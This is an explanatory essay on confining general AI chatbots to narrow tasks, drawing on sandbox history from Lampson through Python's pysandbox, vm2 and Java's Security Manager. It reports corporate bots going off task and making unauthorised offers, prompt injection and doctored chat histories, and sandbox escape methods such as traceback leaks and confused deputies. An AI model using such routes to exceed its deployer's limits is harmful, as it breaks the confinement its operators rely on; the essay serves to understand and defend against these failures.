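# Confining general AI models to narrow tasks: what the history of software sandboxes shows

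## What it means to confine a general-purpose system

Confining a computer system means limiting it to a chosen subset of what it could do, and enforcing that limit even when someone writes input to get around it. Programmers have long wanted to run code from people they did not trust, in languages that could express almost anything, without giving that code full access to the machine. Companies met a similar problem in the 2020s, when they began to put large language models (programs that produce text in reply to text) behind narrow services such as taking food orders. Customers have discovered that the model behind such a service can usually also write software, give medical advice and compose poems.

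### Chatbots that left their task

In March 2026, posts spread online that appeared to show Pepper, the customer service bot of the restaurant chain Chipotle, answering programming questions and writing Python code. Pepper's job is much narrower than that. When it launched in 2020, Marketing Dive described it as a Facebook Messenger bot that finds the nearest restaurant, takes the customer through an order, and handles payment and loyalty programme logins. CX Foundation's *Chipotle’s Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) cites a LinkedIn post by Nishant Hooda, the head of Docket, a company that sells tools for testing such bots. It also reports that Chipotle has since stopped Pepper from holding irrelevant conversations.

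Reports conflict on whether Pepper, Chipotle's chatbot, ever wrote any Python. Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* treats the reports that it did as true. It says that one developer, Maksim Soltan, worked out the protocol behind Pepper's chat window, that another, Rob Dezendorf, connected it to an open-source coding tool, and that Chipotle then changed the product to shut them out. CIO's *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (2026) quotes a Chipotle spokeswoman, who wrote that the viral post "was Photoshopped" and that Pepper does not use generative AI and cannot write code. She did not answer a follow-up question about what Pepper does use. The two developers' published code is better evidence than a screenshot, but neither outlet reports its own test of Pepper. The evidence about Amazon's bot is firmer, because CIO replicated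 the behaviour in examples users had posted, where the bot wrote a program for the Fibonacci sequence and gave a full recipe for spaghetti bolognese.

In December 2025, the clothing retailer Gap's shopping bot answered questions about sex toys and Nazi Germany, according to a report in The Information that Chai describes in *The Gap incident*. The Information also reported that Sierra, the start-up whose software ran the bot, had apologised to Gap. Sierra blamed a "bad actor" who it said had attacked the bots of more than a dozen of its clients. In a statement reported in EMARKETER's *Gap's AI chatbot slip-up spotlights rising brand safety concerns*, the company said its abuse detection had caught every attempt except the one at Gap, where someone had "inadvertently misconfigured" the guardrails. Chai, who works in marketing for another vendor, says there was no sophisticated attack and users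 simply asked. A reporter for The Information also tried two other corporate bots. The bot at Glean, a search company, advised on how much vodka to buy for a party of twenty, and the bot at AutoRabit, which serves software developers, discussed doses of psilocybin.

The best-known case is older, and the evidence for it is a user's screenshots. In December 2023 Chris Bakke, a technology executive, posted a conversation in which a Chevrolet dealership's bot in Watsonville, California, agreed to sell him a new Tahoe for one dollar and called the offer legally binding. Bakke had goaded it into using those words, according to Gizmodo's *I'd Buy That for a Dollar*. Other users claimed that the same bot had given them a Python script. Gizmodo's reporter then tested the bot of a dealership in Massachusetts, which talked about Harry Potter and espionage and wrote a poem about Chevrolet before the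 service suspended the reporter's access.

None of this did much visible damage, and opinions differ on whether it matters. Nik Kale, a member of the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, told CIO that an ordinary question about an order uses 200 to 300 tokens, the word fragments vendors bill by, while a request for a simple program uses more than 2,000. Nader Henein of the research firm Gartner replied that most large companies pay a flat rate or run their own models, so the expense won't seriously hurt them. In some fields, the answer itself can do harm. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives the example of a clinical research platform whose assistant should answer questions about configuring the software. If a user asks it which treatment to choose, an answer could breach regulations even when it is medically correct.

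### How a language model comes to have a job

A language model is a mathematical function with, typically, billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one, appends it and runs the function again. Developers set the weights in two stages, pretraining and fine-tuning. In pretraining, they run an enormous amount of text through the model and, after each batch of predictions, adjust the weights slightly to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. Predicting Python code, recipes or contracts well takes some grasp of each, so the model acquires a range of abilities that nobody chose individually. At this point it only continues text. In fine-tuning, developers train the same weights further on a much smaller set of examples or graded answers that show the behavior they want,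 such as answering questions, keeping a certain tone and refusing dangerous requests. A developer who wants a model to stick to one job can include examples of that too.

The prompt is the text that the model reads before it writes. In a deployed chatbot, it normally begins with a system prompt, which contains the deployer's standing instructions, and continues with the conversation so far. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* gives a short example for a translation app, with instructions to act as a translation chatbot, not to translate profanity and to translate into French. A deployer can rewrite such instructions in minutes without changing the model's weights. Behavior that comes from training is stored in the weights. In late 2025, Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, to reproduce a long document about its values that appeared in no system prompt (Willison 2026).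 Anthropic confirmed that it had used the document in training.

Inside the model, however, the system prompt and the customer's message form a single sequence of tokens. Markers usually separate the two, and fine-tuning teaches the model to give the deployer's part more weight, but no separate mechanism compels it to. Kale, speaking to CIO, called the system prompt "a suggestion, not an enforcement mechanism". This allows prompt injection, in which a model treats text from an untrusted source as instructions. It also makes the model dependent on whoever assembles the prompt. *When AI Meets the Web* (2025) examined 17 plugins that connect more than 10,000 public websites to commercial models, and found that eight of them, used on about 8,000 sites, did not protect the conversation history in transit between the visitor and the bot. A model has no memory of the conversation apart from that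 text, so it treats a doctored history as the real one.

An agent is a language model connected to tools, ordinary programs that can look up an account, send a message or place an order. The prompt lists the tools. When the model's output contains a request in the agreed format, the surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the prompt. This cycle repeats until the task is done. A bot that can submit a burrito order is a limited agent. Krebs on Security (2026) describes agents with much broader access to their user's computer, files and online services, such as OpenClaw, an open-source agent that spread quickly after its release in November 2025.

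A company that wants its bot only to take orders can rely on the model's learned conduct, by describing the job in the system prompt and perhaps fine-tuning the model on examples of staying on the subject. Or it can use an architectural limit, meaning one enforced by something other than that conduct. For example, it could add a separate program that blocks off-topic messages, use an ordering system that accepts only items on the menu, or choose a model that never learned Python. The central question about confining language models is whether training can confine them reliably or whether architectural limits are necessary.

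The chatbot cases do not settle the question. They give no failure rate, because people don't post screenshots of bots declining to write Python. They also don't all count against training. According to Sierra, the fault at Gap was in how the guardrails were configured, and a guardrail that someone must configure can fail however the model behaves. *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (Schneier on Security, 2026) argues that vendors can block particular attacks once they are discovered, but that "general safeguards are impossible with today’s LLMs". A claim about a whole class of systems needs better support than anecdotes. Programming languages offer a longer record of comparable attempts at confinement.

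### The vocabulary of sandboxing

An interpreter is a program that reads instructions written in some language and carries them out. The Python interpreter can add up a column of figures or delete a folder of photographs, depending on the text it receives. A language model behind a chat window is similarly general, and what it does also depends on the text it receives. But Python has a grammar that defines which texts are programs and a reference manual that describes what they do, while requests in English have neither.

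This matters most for the policy, the statement of what the confined system may and may not do. "Take orders and answer questions about the food" doesn't make clear whether a restaurant's bot should split a bill five ways or say whether a sauce is safe for someone with a nut allergy. A policy can be a denylist, which permits everything except what it names, or an allowlist, which forbids everything except what it names. A request that nobody anticipated will therefore get past a denylist but be blocked by an allowlist. In chatbots, the second problem appears as over-refusal, the refusal of requests that the policy was meant to allow. CIO notes how hard it is to restrict a bot to business questions without turning away legitimate ones.

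A sandbox is an environment meant to enforce a policy on untrusted code. An escape occurs when confined code, or a confined model, does something the policy forbids, whether or not anyone intended it or came to harm. By this definition, the vodka advice was an escape if Glean's policy confined the bot to Glean's business, and the spaghetti recipe was one if Amazon's policy had the same limit.

A sandbox's trusted computing base is all the code and hardware that must work correctly for the confinement to hold. "Trusted" means only that the sandbox depends on these parts, and a flaw in any of them can open it. Designers so try to keep the base small enough to check. Sandboxes built inside Python itself failed partly because so much of the language ended up in the base. If a company relies on a system prompt alone to confine a model, the base includes the whole model, with billions of weights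 that nobody can read line by line.

### Lampson's confinement problem

Butler Lampson, a computer scientist, named the problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). He imagined a customer who runs somebody else's service, such as a proprietary program, on private data. System designers already knew how to stop the service from reading files that the customer had not granted it, but it might still fail to perform as advertised or leak the customer's data to the service's owner. Bad performance shows up in wrong outputs, whereas a leak generally leaves no sign. Lampson addressed only leaks, remarking that bad performance did not seem to have any general technical solution short of certifying the program.

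A service can leak data in many ways. If it has memory, it can store the data and return it the next time its owner calls the service. It can write the data to a file or send it in a message to another process. It can encode a few bits in the bill, which the owner must see. It can open and close files in a pattern that another program detects, because the system refuses to open a file already in use. It can also vary how heavily it uses the machine, so that a program running at the same time can read the signal from changes in speed.

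To block these paths, Lampson first required a confined program to be memoryless, unable to keep information from one call to the next. A rule of total isolation, which forbids the program to call any other program, is then enough to confine it. That rule is useless in practice because nearly every program needs the supervisor, the part of the operating system that handles files, memory and the sharing of processor time. Lampson's rule of transitivity instead lets a confined program call other programs, as long as the customer trusts them or they are confined too. The supervisor cannot run confined, so the customer has to trust it, which makes it part of what later writers would call the trusted computing base.

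The supervisor can deal with leaks through storage fairly directly, once its designers have identified every kind of storage it provides. That leaves legitimate channels, such as the bill, and covert channels, which nobody designed to carry information, such as the load on the machine. For both, Lampson proposed masking, in which the caller determines everything the program feeds into them. If a customer fixes the bill in advance, as with a purchase order, the program can't encode information in it. The supervisor must then enforce the caller's specification by making the program's effect on covert channels match it, if need be by slowing the program down or generating pointless disk traffic. This can use a lot of computing resources, so Lampson offered a less demanding alternative for customers who could accept a small leak, capping its rate.

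In the 1973 note, Lampson acknowledged two limits that still apply. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, so the argument rested on the leaks Lampson could think of. Lampson also never aimed to keep every program working under confinement, and one that needs something the rules forbid will break.

Lampson also wrote that being confined is "not an intrinsic property of a program but a constraint" that someone imposes when the program runs. The customer does not need to know what is in the service or what its author intended, because the rules hold for any program. A model fine-tuned to talk only about burritos is not confined in this sense, even if it is very well behaved, because its restraint is a property of the model itself. Anyone who relies on that restraint has to trust the model.

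The parallel with Lampson is imperfect. He wanted to protect callers from a service that might leak their data, while a company with a chatbot wants to keep callers from getting more out of the service than it means to give. A bot that writes Python when it should take orders leaks no secrets, but it fails to perform as advertised, a danger that Lampson set aside for lack of a general solution.

### Saying, causing and being able

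Some of the difficulty eases once it is clear what is being limited. A deployer may want to limit what the system says, or what effects it can cause, such as placing orders, moving money or changing files. It may also want to limit what the system is able to do, so that it lacks the relevant knowledge or skill. Someone who asks whether a bot is "locked down" could mean any of these, and a deployment can meet one limit while breaking another.

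Suppose an ordering bot's only tool sends orders to the kitchen, and a customer gets it to write a Python program. The limit on what the bot says has failed, but the limit on its effects has held, apart from the cost of the extra tokens. The program is text on the customer's screen, and the kitchen receives nothing.

A request can stay on topic and still cause a failure. Taco Bell's parent company had voice ordering at more than 100 drive-throughs in 13 US states by late 2024, according to United Nations University's *When AI Takes Your Order*. Schneier on Security repeats a story that one customer crashed the system by ordering 18,000 cups of water. A filter for off-topic conversation wouldn't catch this, because ordering a drink at a restaurant is on topic. A human worker would have recognized the order as absurd, and a cap on quantities in the ordinary software that receives the order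 would have blocked it without needing to understand language.

The line between what a bot says and what it does is not always clear. The Watsonville dealership never honoured its bot's one-dollar sale, but Air Canada's bot promised a customer a discount that was no longer available, and the promise had legal consequences. According to CX Foundation, the airline argued in a small claims court that the bot was responsible for its own actions, and the defence failed. The bot's statement had this effect even though no tool had issued a refund, so a deployer in that position has to treat some sentences as actions.

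In all these cases the third limit was absent. A general model that declines to write Python still has the ability, and its refusal is only as reliable as the mechanism behind it. Kate Leggett, an analyst at Forrester, suggested to CIO that companies replace large models with small, single-subject ones, though she conceded that this is the most expensive option. A model that could not program would need no rule against programming. But it could still enter an order for 18,000 cups of water, because that takes only the ability the restaurant is paying for.

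## Removing dangerous features from inside Python and JavaScript

The most direct way to confine code in a general-purpose language is to remove the dangerous parts of the language. The programmer starts with the complete interpreter and hides or blocks the functions that open files, start other programs or load more code. The untrusted code then runs with whatever is left, in the same process and memory as the application that called it. This is fast and convenient because the application can pass objects directly to the untrusted code, whereas separate processes have to convert everything they exchange into a stream of bytes.

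Developers have built sandboxes of this kind for Python and JavaScript again and again, and other people have kept getting out of them.

### Why blocked functions stay within reach

Almost everything a Python or JavaScript program handles is an object, a bundle of data and functions, and objects refer to other objects. In Python, a list refers to its type, the type refers to more general types, and a function refers to the variables of the file that defined it. Programmers follow these links when they debug or extend a program. A program's ability to examine its own parts in this way is called introspection.

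This kind of sandbox removes references that code could use to reach dangerous features. Python Wiki's notes on one from 2009 describe its method as removing "evil attributes" (named parts of objects) and "evil builtins" (functions that are always available). But a function whose name is hidden still exists, because the host application needs it, and sandboxed code can still reach it through any other chain of references that leads to it.

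Errors often supply such a chain. When a Python function fails, the interpreter builds a traceback, a record of the functions that were running. If trusted code called the untrusted code, the traceback includes the trusted function, with links to its variables. Python's ordinary string formatting, which inserts values into text, can also read an object's attributes, so Python Security, a reference site, lists it among the language's dangerous functions. JavaScript has similar problems. The documentation of vm2, a JavaScript sandbox, lists the chains through which objects inherit properties, the constructors that code can reach from an error, and timing gaps in asynchronous code.

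Untrusted code can also escape a sandbox through the functions the sandbox provides. Suppose one of these functions opens files for reading only. It runs with the host's full authority, so it has to check each request before acting on it. If the check relies on anything the untrusted code can redefine, that code can control the result. Security researchers use the term "confused deputy" for a trusted program that is tricked into misusing its authority.

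### Python from rexec to safelite

Python once came with two modules for running untrusted code. The rexec module ran the code with a reduced set of built-in functions, and Bastion wrapped an object so that the code could use only chosen parts of it. The core developer Nick Coghlan (2013) called both modules "long dead" in a mailing-list discussion, *The pysandbox project is broken*.

In February 2009, Python's developers discussed why the language's old restricted mode had failed. One of them remembered it as dying from a thousand cuts. Martin von Löwis replied that it had survived one break after another until "new-style classes hit an artery" (quoted in van Rossum 2009, *Challenge*). This redesign joined Python's built-in types and programmers' own classes into one system. Nobody made the change with sandboxes in mind, but it altered the links between objects on which the restricted mode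 depended. Guido van Rossum, Python's creator, also recalled that Samuele Pedroni had cracked the mode with a confused deputy attack, in which he got the supervising code to call one of its own functions with arguments that the sandboxed code had supplied.

The discussion arose because a developer who signs as tav wrote a new sandbox, safelite.py, and offered dinner to the first person who broke it. On 23 February, tav announced in *Challenge* (2009) that Victor Stinner had won using a built-in function that reloads modules. (Stinner later dated the challenge to 2010, but the messages are from 2009.) More breaks followed within hours. A participant named Farshid replaced a type-checking function that safelite used to get the unrestricted file object, an attack tav called "beautiful". Van Rossum finished an attack that someone called Ian had half worked out. His message in *Challenge* (2009)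 shows safelite's read-only file opener creating a new file, because the opener checked the requested mode with a comparison that the untrusted code had defined.

Tav wanted a small patch to Python that would restrict the dangerous attributes, and used the challenge to find them. Each break added to the list. At one point tav conceded that van Rossum had been right that there were more variables to restrict, but was still happy because the patch had only grown from six lines to seven.

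### Stinner's three years with pysandbox

Stinner thought tav had found something worth developing. He added more protections and released pysandbox 1.0 in June 2010. A few months earlier, he had written in *Challenge* (Stinner, 2010) that a foolproof sandbox without help from the operating system was "just impossible", because nobody could write an exhaustive list of what to forbid, though he said PHP had tried.

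Stinner (2013) describes what happened next in *The pysandbox project is broken*. A chat bot on a French Python channel ran visitors' code inside pysandbox, and most of the visitors were hackers looking for a hole. After three months, one of them found it. Untrusted code could alter the dictionary (Python's table of names and values) in which the interpreter looks up its built-in functions, and could therefore tamper with the functions that protected the sandbox. Stinner wanted to replace that dictionary with a protected type of his own, but the standard interpreter, CPython, required a real dictionary. He instead blocked the common ways of deleting items from any dictionary. Just after that fix, someone altered the same dictionary by a method he had not blocked, and he blocked that too.

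Seven months later, Stinner made another batch of changes. He removed the time limit on untrusted code because it had no effect on long calculations inside functions written in C. He also blocked one attribute to work around a bug that crashed the interpreter, then had to unblock it on Python 2.5 because of a different bug.

In autumn 2013, participants in a security challenge found two escapes from pysandbox in less than a day. One used a traceback to reach the trusted code's variables. The other used the function that compiles source code. Python prints the line containing a syntax error to help the programmer, and an attacker could exploit this to read files from the disk one line at a time. Stinner patched both escapes and began a redesign that ran untrusted code in a separate process, but he gave up in November.

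He regarded the leak through error messages as proof that CPython could not contain a sandbox. He had blocked the function that opens files, but the interpreter still read files to show source lines in error messages, as it was designed to do. Removing those lines for all Python users was not acceptable. To be sure that no other feature bypassed the sandbox in a similar way, a reviewer would have had to audit the core of the interpreter. Two of its directories alone held more than 126,000 lines of C, all of it in pysandbox's trusted computing base.

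The other reason was that pysandbox had become nearly useless. Programs inside it could no longer delete an item from a dictionary, a basic operation in Python. The application could not pass them arbitrary objects, and in the redesigned version everything had to cross between processes as bytes. Nobody could switch off an individual protection, because the security depended on all of them. Stinner wrote that people could not use pysandbox in practice for anything more complex than evaluating "1+(2*3)", though companies had been asking him about using it in production.

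Josiah Carlson, whose reply Coghlan quotes, agreed that pysandbox was broken but blamed Stinner's approach of starting with a complete Python and removing features, which he called "a game of whack-a-mole". Carlson would have started by defining what was safe and exposing only that. He admitted that anyone who follows this advice will more or less end up writing a new Python runtime.

In April 2016, Ribbens invited the same mailing list to break another restricted Python, using almost the same subject line that tav had used seven years earlier (Ribbens 2016, *Challenge*).

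### vm2 and the escape its maintainers could not fix

The best-known attempt in JavaScript is vm2, a library for Node.js, the software that runs JavaScript outside a browser. Patrik Simek started it around 2014 so that applications could run untrusted code in their own process without losing speed. It relies on proxies, objects that stand in for other objects and intercept every attempt to use them. Untrusted code is supposed to reach the host application's objects only through proxies. This is in theory more thorough than blocking functions by name, because it covers objects the programmer never thought about. But an attacker needs only one host object that enters the sandbox without a proxy, because links lead from that object to the rest of the host.

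More than 200,000 projects on GitHub used vm2 by 2023, according to Vonblankenburg's *The indomitable maintainer spirit versus the indifferent cruelty of JavaScript* (2023). He counted eight GitHub security advisories for it in the preceding year, seven of them within four months, and none in the eight years before. The lack of earlier advisories does not show that vm2 was safe, because the CVE catalogue, a public register of security flaws, has entries for versions before 3.6.11. In April 2023, Singapore's cybersecurity agency issued a national alert, *Critical Vulnerabilities in vm2 Library* (CSA Singapore, 2023), about two of the new escapes.

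In May 2023 SeungHyun Lee, of a security laboratory at the Korean university KAIST, reported escapes that the maintainers could not fix. In the vm2 thread *Discontinued*, they attributed the escapes to Node, which had started intercepting some calls that its underlying engine should have handled, letting objects cross the boundary without a proxy. The main maintainer, who goes by XmiliaH, saw no fix except changing the whole sandboxing strategy. Simek closed the project in July, citing the growing complexity of Node and an escape "so complicated that fixing it seems impossible".

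One user in the thread asked whether rejecting any code that contained certain suspicious words would help, and another participant answered that there were many other ways to make the same calls. Another user had removed everything from the sandbox except arrays and plain objects, and found that none of the published attacks worked any more. That team only needed to run very simple code, so it could do without the removed features. Many others seem to have changed nothing. Ecosyste.ms' *Advisories* shows about seven million downloads of vm2 in a single month, some ten months after the publication of a critical escape for which it listed no fixed version.

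### The escapes of 2026

Simek revived vm2 in late October 2025 with a code change titled "Resurrection". heise's *JavaScript Sandbox vm2* found no explanation of why a project its founder had judged unmanageable could now be managed. The revived version had its first critical escape by January 2026. Code inside vm2 could use two kinds of promise (an object that stands for a result not yet available), but vm2 cleaned the errors passing through only one kind.

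The *CVE History* on releasealert.dev lists 41 CVE records for vm2 up to the middle of 2026. Twelve date from before the revival and 29 from 2026, 19 of which are rated critical. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Vm2 package* is longer, with at least 45 entries for 2026 by early December. The lists overlap, so adding their totals would count some vulnerabilities twice. Some entries describe crashes or leaked file paths rather than escapes to full control of the machine, and others apply only if the application has turned on a risky option.

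The rise also partly reflects how hard people were looking for flaws. Epoch AI (2026) found a large jump in vulnerability reports across the software industry from April 2026, when Anthropic announced a model that it said could discover flaws autonomously. But reports did not increase equally for every JavaScript sandbox. Simek had recommended isolated-vm as a replacement, which gives untrusted code its own instance of the JavaScript engine with separate memory. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Isolated-Vm package* has no entry later than 2022. This suggests but does not show that isolated-vm is safer, because fewer people may have examined it.

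Several of the advisories describe new features of JavaScript or Node that reopened a boundary the maintainers had closed. One critical escape, GitLab's *CVE-2026-26332* (2026), used SuppressedError, an error type recently added to the language. Another, OSV's *CVE-2026-26956* (2026), worked only on version 25 of Node and went through WebAssembly, a compact code format that JavaScript engines also run. A third, OSV's *CVE-2026-47210* (2026), relied on a newer facility that lets WebAssembly wait for promises. The maintainers removed its entry points in version 3.11.4, but attackers then reached the same weakness on Node 26 through a different WebAssembly function, according to GitLab's list. New-style classes had ended Python's restricted mode in the same way. The people who extend a language have no duty to preserve somebody else's sandbox, so the sandbox's maintainers have to examine every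 release for new escape paths.

Many of the other flaws survived an earlier repair. Version 3.10.0 patched one of the escapes that had ended the project in 2023, but a 2026 record describes that patch as insufficient. A check added against the other 2023 escape looked for one particular setting and failed if the application left that setting out. GitLab's *GHSA-2cm2-m3w5-gp2f* (2026), from May, is one sentence stating that the fix for an earlier advisory was incomplete. The maintainers also tried several times to clean error objects. They had overlooked the field that records one error as the cause of another. After they covered it, one attack avoided the cleaning by calling a function indirectly, and another did so by making the same error appear twice.

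A defence can itself create a vulnerability. GCVE's *CVE-2026-44008* (2026) concerns a function that vm2's maintainers had added to neutralise an attack on arrays. As it ran, the function could call code that the sandboxed program controlled, which gave that program the objects the function was meant to keep from it. The maintainers fixed the function and wrote a rule against the pattern. GitLab later added an entry to its list for the same pattern in a different part of vm2.

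### What the module lists left out

vm2 also has a mode in which untrusted code can load some of Node's built-in modules, which handle files, networks and other programs. An application can write an allowlist of modules, or permit all of them except those it names. The maintainers also keep a denylist of modules they consider too dangerous to permit. The 2026 advisories about these lists are the easiest to understand because they don't involve subtle properties of JavaScript.

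According to releasealert.dev, the denylist blocked several modules that can run code in the host but missed two others that can do the same. Before version 3.12.1, it also omitted the module used mainly to start other programs. Applications that chose for themselves which module names to block left similar gaps. Some blocked Node's file module but left a second module with nearly the same functions available under another name. Others blocked the public networking modules but not the internal ones beneath them. The vm2 documentation warns that permitting everything is dangerous because Node's developers can add new modules at any time.

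Allowlists worked better but also failed, sometimes through simple errors in matching names. For a while, a program that vm2 allowed to load one package could also load any package whose name began with the same letters. In late September 2026, OffSeq, a site that tracks security threats, reported another flaw in how vm2 decides which outside packages a program may load.

The more instructive failures occurred when the allowlist worked as written, because an allowlist limits a program only as far as the permitted modules are limited. An application might reasonably permit the modules for cryptography or databases. Both contain functions that load additional machine code from a file, and vm2 ran those functions with the full authority of the host. The untrusted program could not alter the modules, which vm2 had made read-only, but it could call their functions to do things it had no right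 to do itself.

An AI product that runs model-written code inside vm2 inherits vm2's flaws, because the sandbox treats a program the same way whoever wrote it. The code can be dangerous even if the model isn't hostile, because someone may have influenced it through a prompt injection in a web page the model read. The vm2 advisories cover the library and not the products built on it, so they don't show how many AI tools were exposed.

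A coding agent that checks each command against a list of forbidden ones before running it applies the same method to the shell, the interpreter through which people start programs by typing their names. Many programs can start other programs or write files, so forbidding one command still leaves other ways to get the same effect, as it did in Python. Even a short list of permitted commands lets the agent do anything that the most powerful command on it can do.

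### What in-language sandboxes are good for

People who still defend these sandboxes mostly make weaker claims about them. In a later discussion among Python developers, *Extending subinterpreters with sandboxing capabilities*, somebody complained that programmers could get around one of Python's protective wrappers. A core developer answered with van Rossum's explanation that the wrapper existed so that people "don't accidentally update" the wrong thing, not to stop a determined person. Python is designed for "consenting adults", and a barrier that catches their mistakes is useful even if anyone can bypass it deliberately. A participant in the 2010 discussion of pysandbox similarly guessed that Google's Python sandbox mainly served to show programmers what they could and couldn't do, while the operating system provided the security.

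Stinner also distinguished between protecting files and networks and protecting objects inside the program, for example by letting untrusted code read some data but not change it. An operating system can't do the second job because it doesn't distinguish between objects within a process. Only something inside the language can separate them, and Stinner offered pysandbox as a possible way to do this.

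The maintainers of vm2 now take a position close to this. They tell users to expect new bypasses and never to make vm2 the only line of defence. They think it may still suit code from fairly trusted sources, such as vetted plugins, in applications that need fast, close interaction with host objects and that add other protections. They sensibly recommend stronger isolation for running code from strangers, although that is what most people would want a sandbox for.

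Others hold that the method failed because of the languages and could work in a different one. Christian Heimes, another Python developer, replied to Stinner's announcement by suggesting that a limited, well-defined subset of Python might work, starting from a clear statement of the threats. Coghlan, who quotes Heimes, added that Brett Cannon had explored a Python built around object capabilities, in which code can use only what it is given. In the later discussion one developer said it was feasible to sandbox Python the language, but not to sandbox CPython from the inside. A colleague thought that it would take "a massive rewrite" and that the result might not be recognisable as Python.

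One participant there was unconvinced, because he had asked for a problem that was impossible to solve and people kept showing him unsolved ones. Many of the known escapes looked to him like ordinary bugs. He has a point, since no number of broken sandboxes proves that the next one must break. He also argued that JavaScript had already succeeded with proxies, because getting the real object out of one is probably impossible. vm2's record is a fair test of that argument, and it suggests that the strength of the proxy matters less than he thought. Most of the attackers escaped without getting the real object out of a proxy. They found an object that nobody had wrapped, or a proxy that passed on a request it should have refused. OSV's *CVE-2026-44005* (2026) describes a case of the second kind, in which sandboxed code could rewrite the basic objects from which everything in the host application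 inherits.

The Python developers' advice on running untrusted code has hardly changed since 2013, when Coghlan described the standard answer as using a separate process and letting the operating system confine it. Stinner reached the same conclusion and pointed to PyPy, an alternative Python implementation whose sandbox also controls the whole process from outside.

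## Permission checks throughout the Java runtime

Java was designed with hostile programs in mind, unlike the languages whose programs Safelite, pysandbox and vm2 tried to confine. Sun Microsystems released Java in mid-1995 with HotJava, a web browser that could download small programs called applets and run them inside a page. Anyone who opened a page ran whatever code its author had put there, so Sun built a sandbox into the Java runtime, which consists of the standard library and the software that loads and runs Java programs.

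Java's sandbox left dangerous functions in the library, and a component called the Security Manager checked whether a program had permission each time it called one. Java's maintainers disabled the Security Manager after more than 25 years, partly because hardly anyone was using it.

### From two kinds of code to separate permissions

At first, Java let code on the user's own machine do anything but gave downloaded code access to only a few resources, as Oracle's *Java SE Platform Security Architecture* explains. The library was small enough for its developers to put a check in front of every sensitive operation. Java 1.0 had only eight core packages, according to *JEP 411* (Mullan, 2021), the proposal that began phasing out the Security Manager.

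Java 1.1 added database connections, calls to other machines and much else. It also let users trust an applet that carried a digital signature. Sun no longer wanted all trusted code to have access to everything, so in Java 1.2 it redesigned the Security Manager around the principle of least privilege, under which code should get only the access it needs for its task. Application code now started with very few permissions. A policy file granted more, such as permission to read a particular directory, depending on where the code came from.

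The runtime attached permissions to each class (Java's basic unit of code) when loading it. Classes from the standard library received every permission, which put the whole library in the sandbox's trusted computing base. The Security Manager was a Java object in the same memory as the applets. Type safety protected it by guaranteeing that a program can't treat a number as a memory address or one kind of object as another. An attacker who broke that guarantee could switch the Security Manager off.

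### Inspecting every caller

Before a library method opened a file, it called the Security Manager, which had to determine which code was responsible for the request. The method's direct caller was often another library method, so the Security Manager examined the call stack, the runtime's record of method calls in progress, with one entry, or frame, per call. This technique is called stack inspection.

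*Stack Inspection* (Fournet and Gordon, 2002) describes an applet that tries to display a secret file. The applet has permission to draw on the screen but not to read files. It calls a library method that displays files, which calls a second library method that reads them, which calls the Security Manager. The Security Manager then checks the three frames on the stack, starting with the newest. The reading and displaying methods both have permission to read files, but the applet, in the third frame, does not, so the Security Manager raises an error. If it had checked only the reading method's direct caller, the displaying method, it would have allowed the read.

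A request has only the permissions that every class on the call stack has. If those classes have the permission sets P₁, P₂, …, Pₙ, the request has the permissions in P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ.

This rule would block harmless requests if it had no exceptions. Suppose an applet calls a library method that reads the operating system's version from a file. The read would fail because the applet is on the stack. To allow it, the library method's author can wrap the read in a call to doPrivileged, which marks the method's frame. The search checks the marked frame and then stops, so it never reaches the applet. The author is vouching that no caller can misuse the action, which is reasonable here because the applet can't choose which file the method reads. An applet can't get around the check by marking its own frame, because the search still checks that frame and finds that the applet lacks the permission.

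*Understanding Java Stack Inspection* (Wallach and Felten, 1998) reports that all the major Java vendors adopted stack inspection because it allowed more flexible policies than the original sandbox. When the search reached the end of the stack without an answer, Netscape refused the request, while Sun and Microsoft allowed it.

### The confused deputy

Stack inspection was meant to prevent a kind of attack older than Java. Norm Hardy, a system designer, described it in *The Confused Deputy* with a story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's customers could run a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions) and name a file to receive its debugging output. The company also wanted the compiler to record which language features people used in a statistics file, so it gave the compiler a licence to write to any file in the directory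 that held it. That directory, the compiler's own, also contained the billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. Because the compiler had the licence, the operating system let it overwrite the file, and Tymshare lost its billing information.

Hardy could not find a good place for a check. The compiler could refuse to write debugging output to that directory, but some users might legitimately want output there. It could refuse the name of the billing file, but the directory held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until the company added the licence. The problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and the licence, and no way to indicate which one it was using. Tymshare's engineers added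 a system call for choosing between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy came to prefer a design in which a program receives a reference that identifies a file and carries the right to write to it.

Stack inspection handles the Tymshare case quite well. The customer had no right to the billing file, so the permissions that the customer and the compiler shared would not have included it. The compiler's programmers would have let only writes to the statistics file rely on the compiler's permissions alone.

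But the stack contains only the calls still in progress. Fournet and Gordon give the example of a trusted method that calls untrusted code to get a file name and then displays that file. The untrusted code has finished before the check, so its frame is no longer on the stack and the read succeeds. The same problem arises when untrusted code changes a shared variable or returns a function that trusted code runs later. Fournet and Gordon warn that even a careful review of all the code that handles permissions may not yield any strong guarantee.

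A second gap came from Java's own library, where many methods did not follow the rule. In *Hardening Java's Access Control by Abolishing Implicit Privilege Elevation*, Holzinger, Hermann and colleagues found 35 methods that could skip the search, usually because the direct caller looked trustworthy. Library authors had added these shortcuts for speed and convenience. Suppose a file-opening method skips the check for callers inside the library. Years later, another developer adds a convenience method to the library that passes any file name to it. An applet can now open any file by calling the new method, because the file-opening method sees only library code as its direct caller. The developer has created a confused deputy without changing any security code. One real check depended on the exact number of frames on the stack, and the source included a comment warning against reorganising the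 code around it.

The researchers removed the shortcuts from 32 of the 35 methods and changed the library's own 1,399 calls to them so that each explicitly invoked the library's privileges. They measured no loss of speed on a standard set of test applications, which weakens the main reason for having shortcuts. Two methods had to keep theirs because the permission check itself used them and would otherwise have called itself forever. The conversion also preserved any confused deputy already in the library, since it gave explicit privileges to harmful calls as well as harmless ones.

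### From the first breaks to the exploit collections

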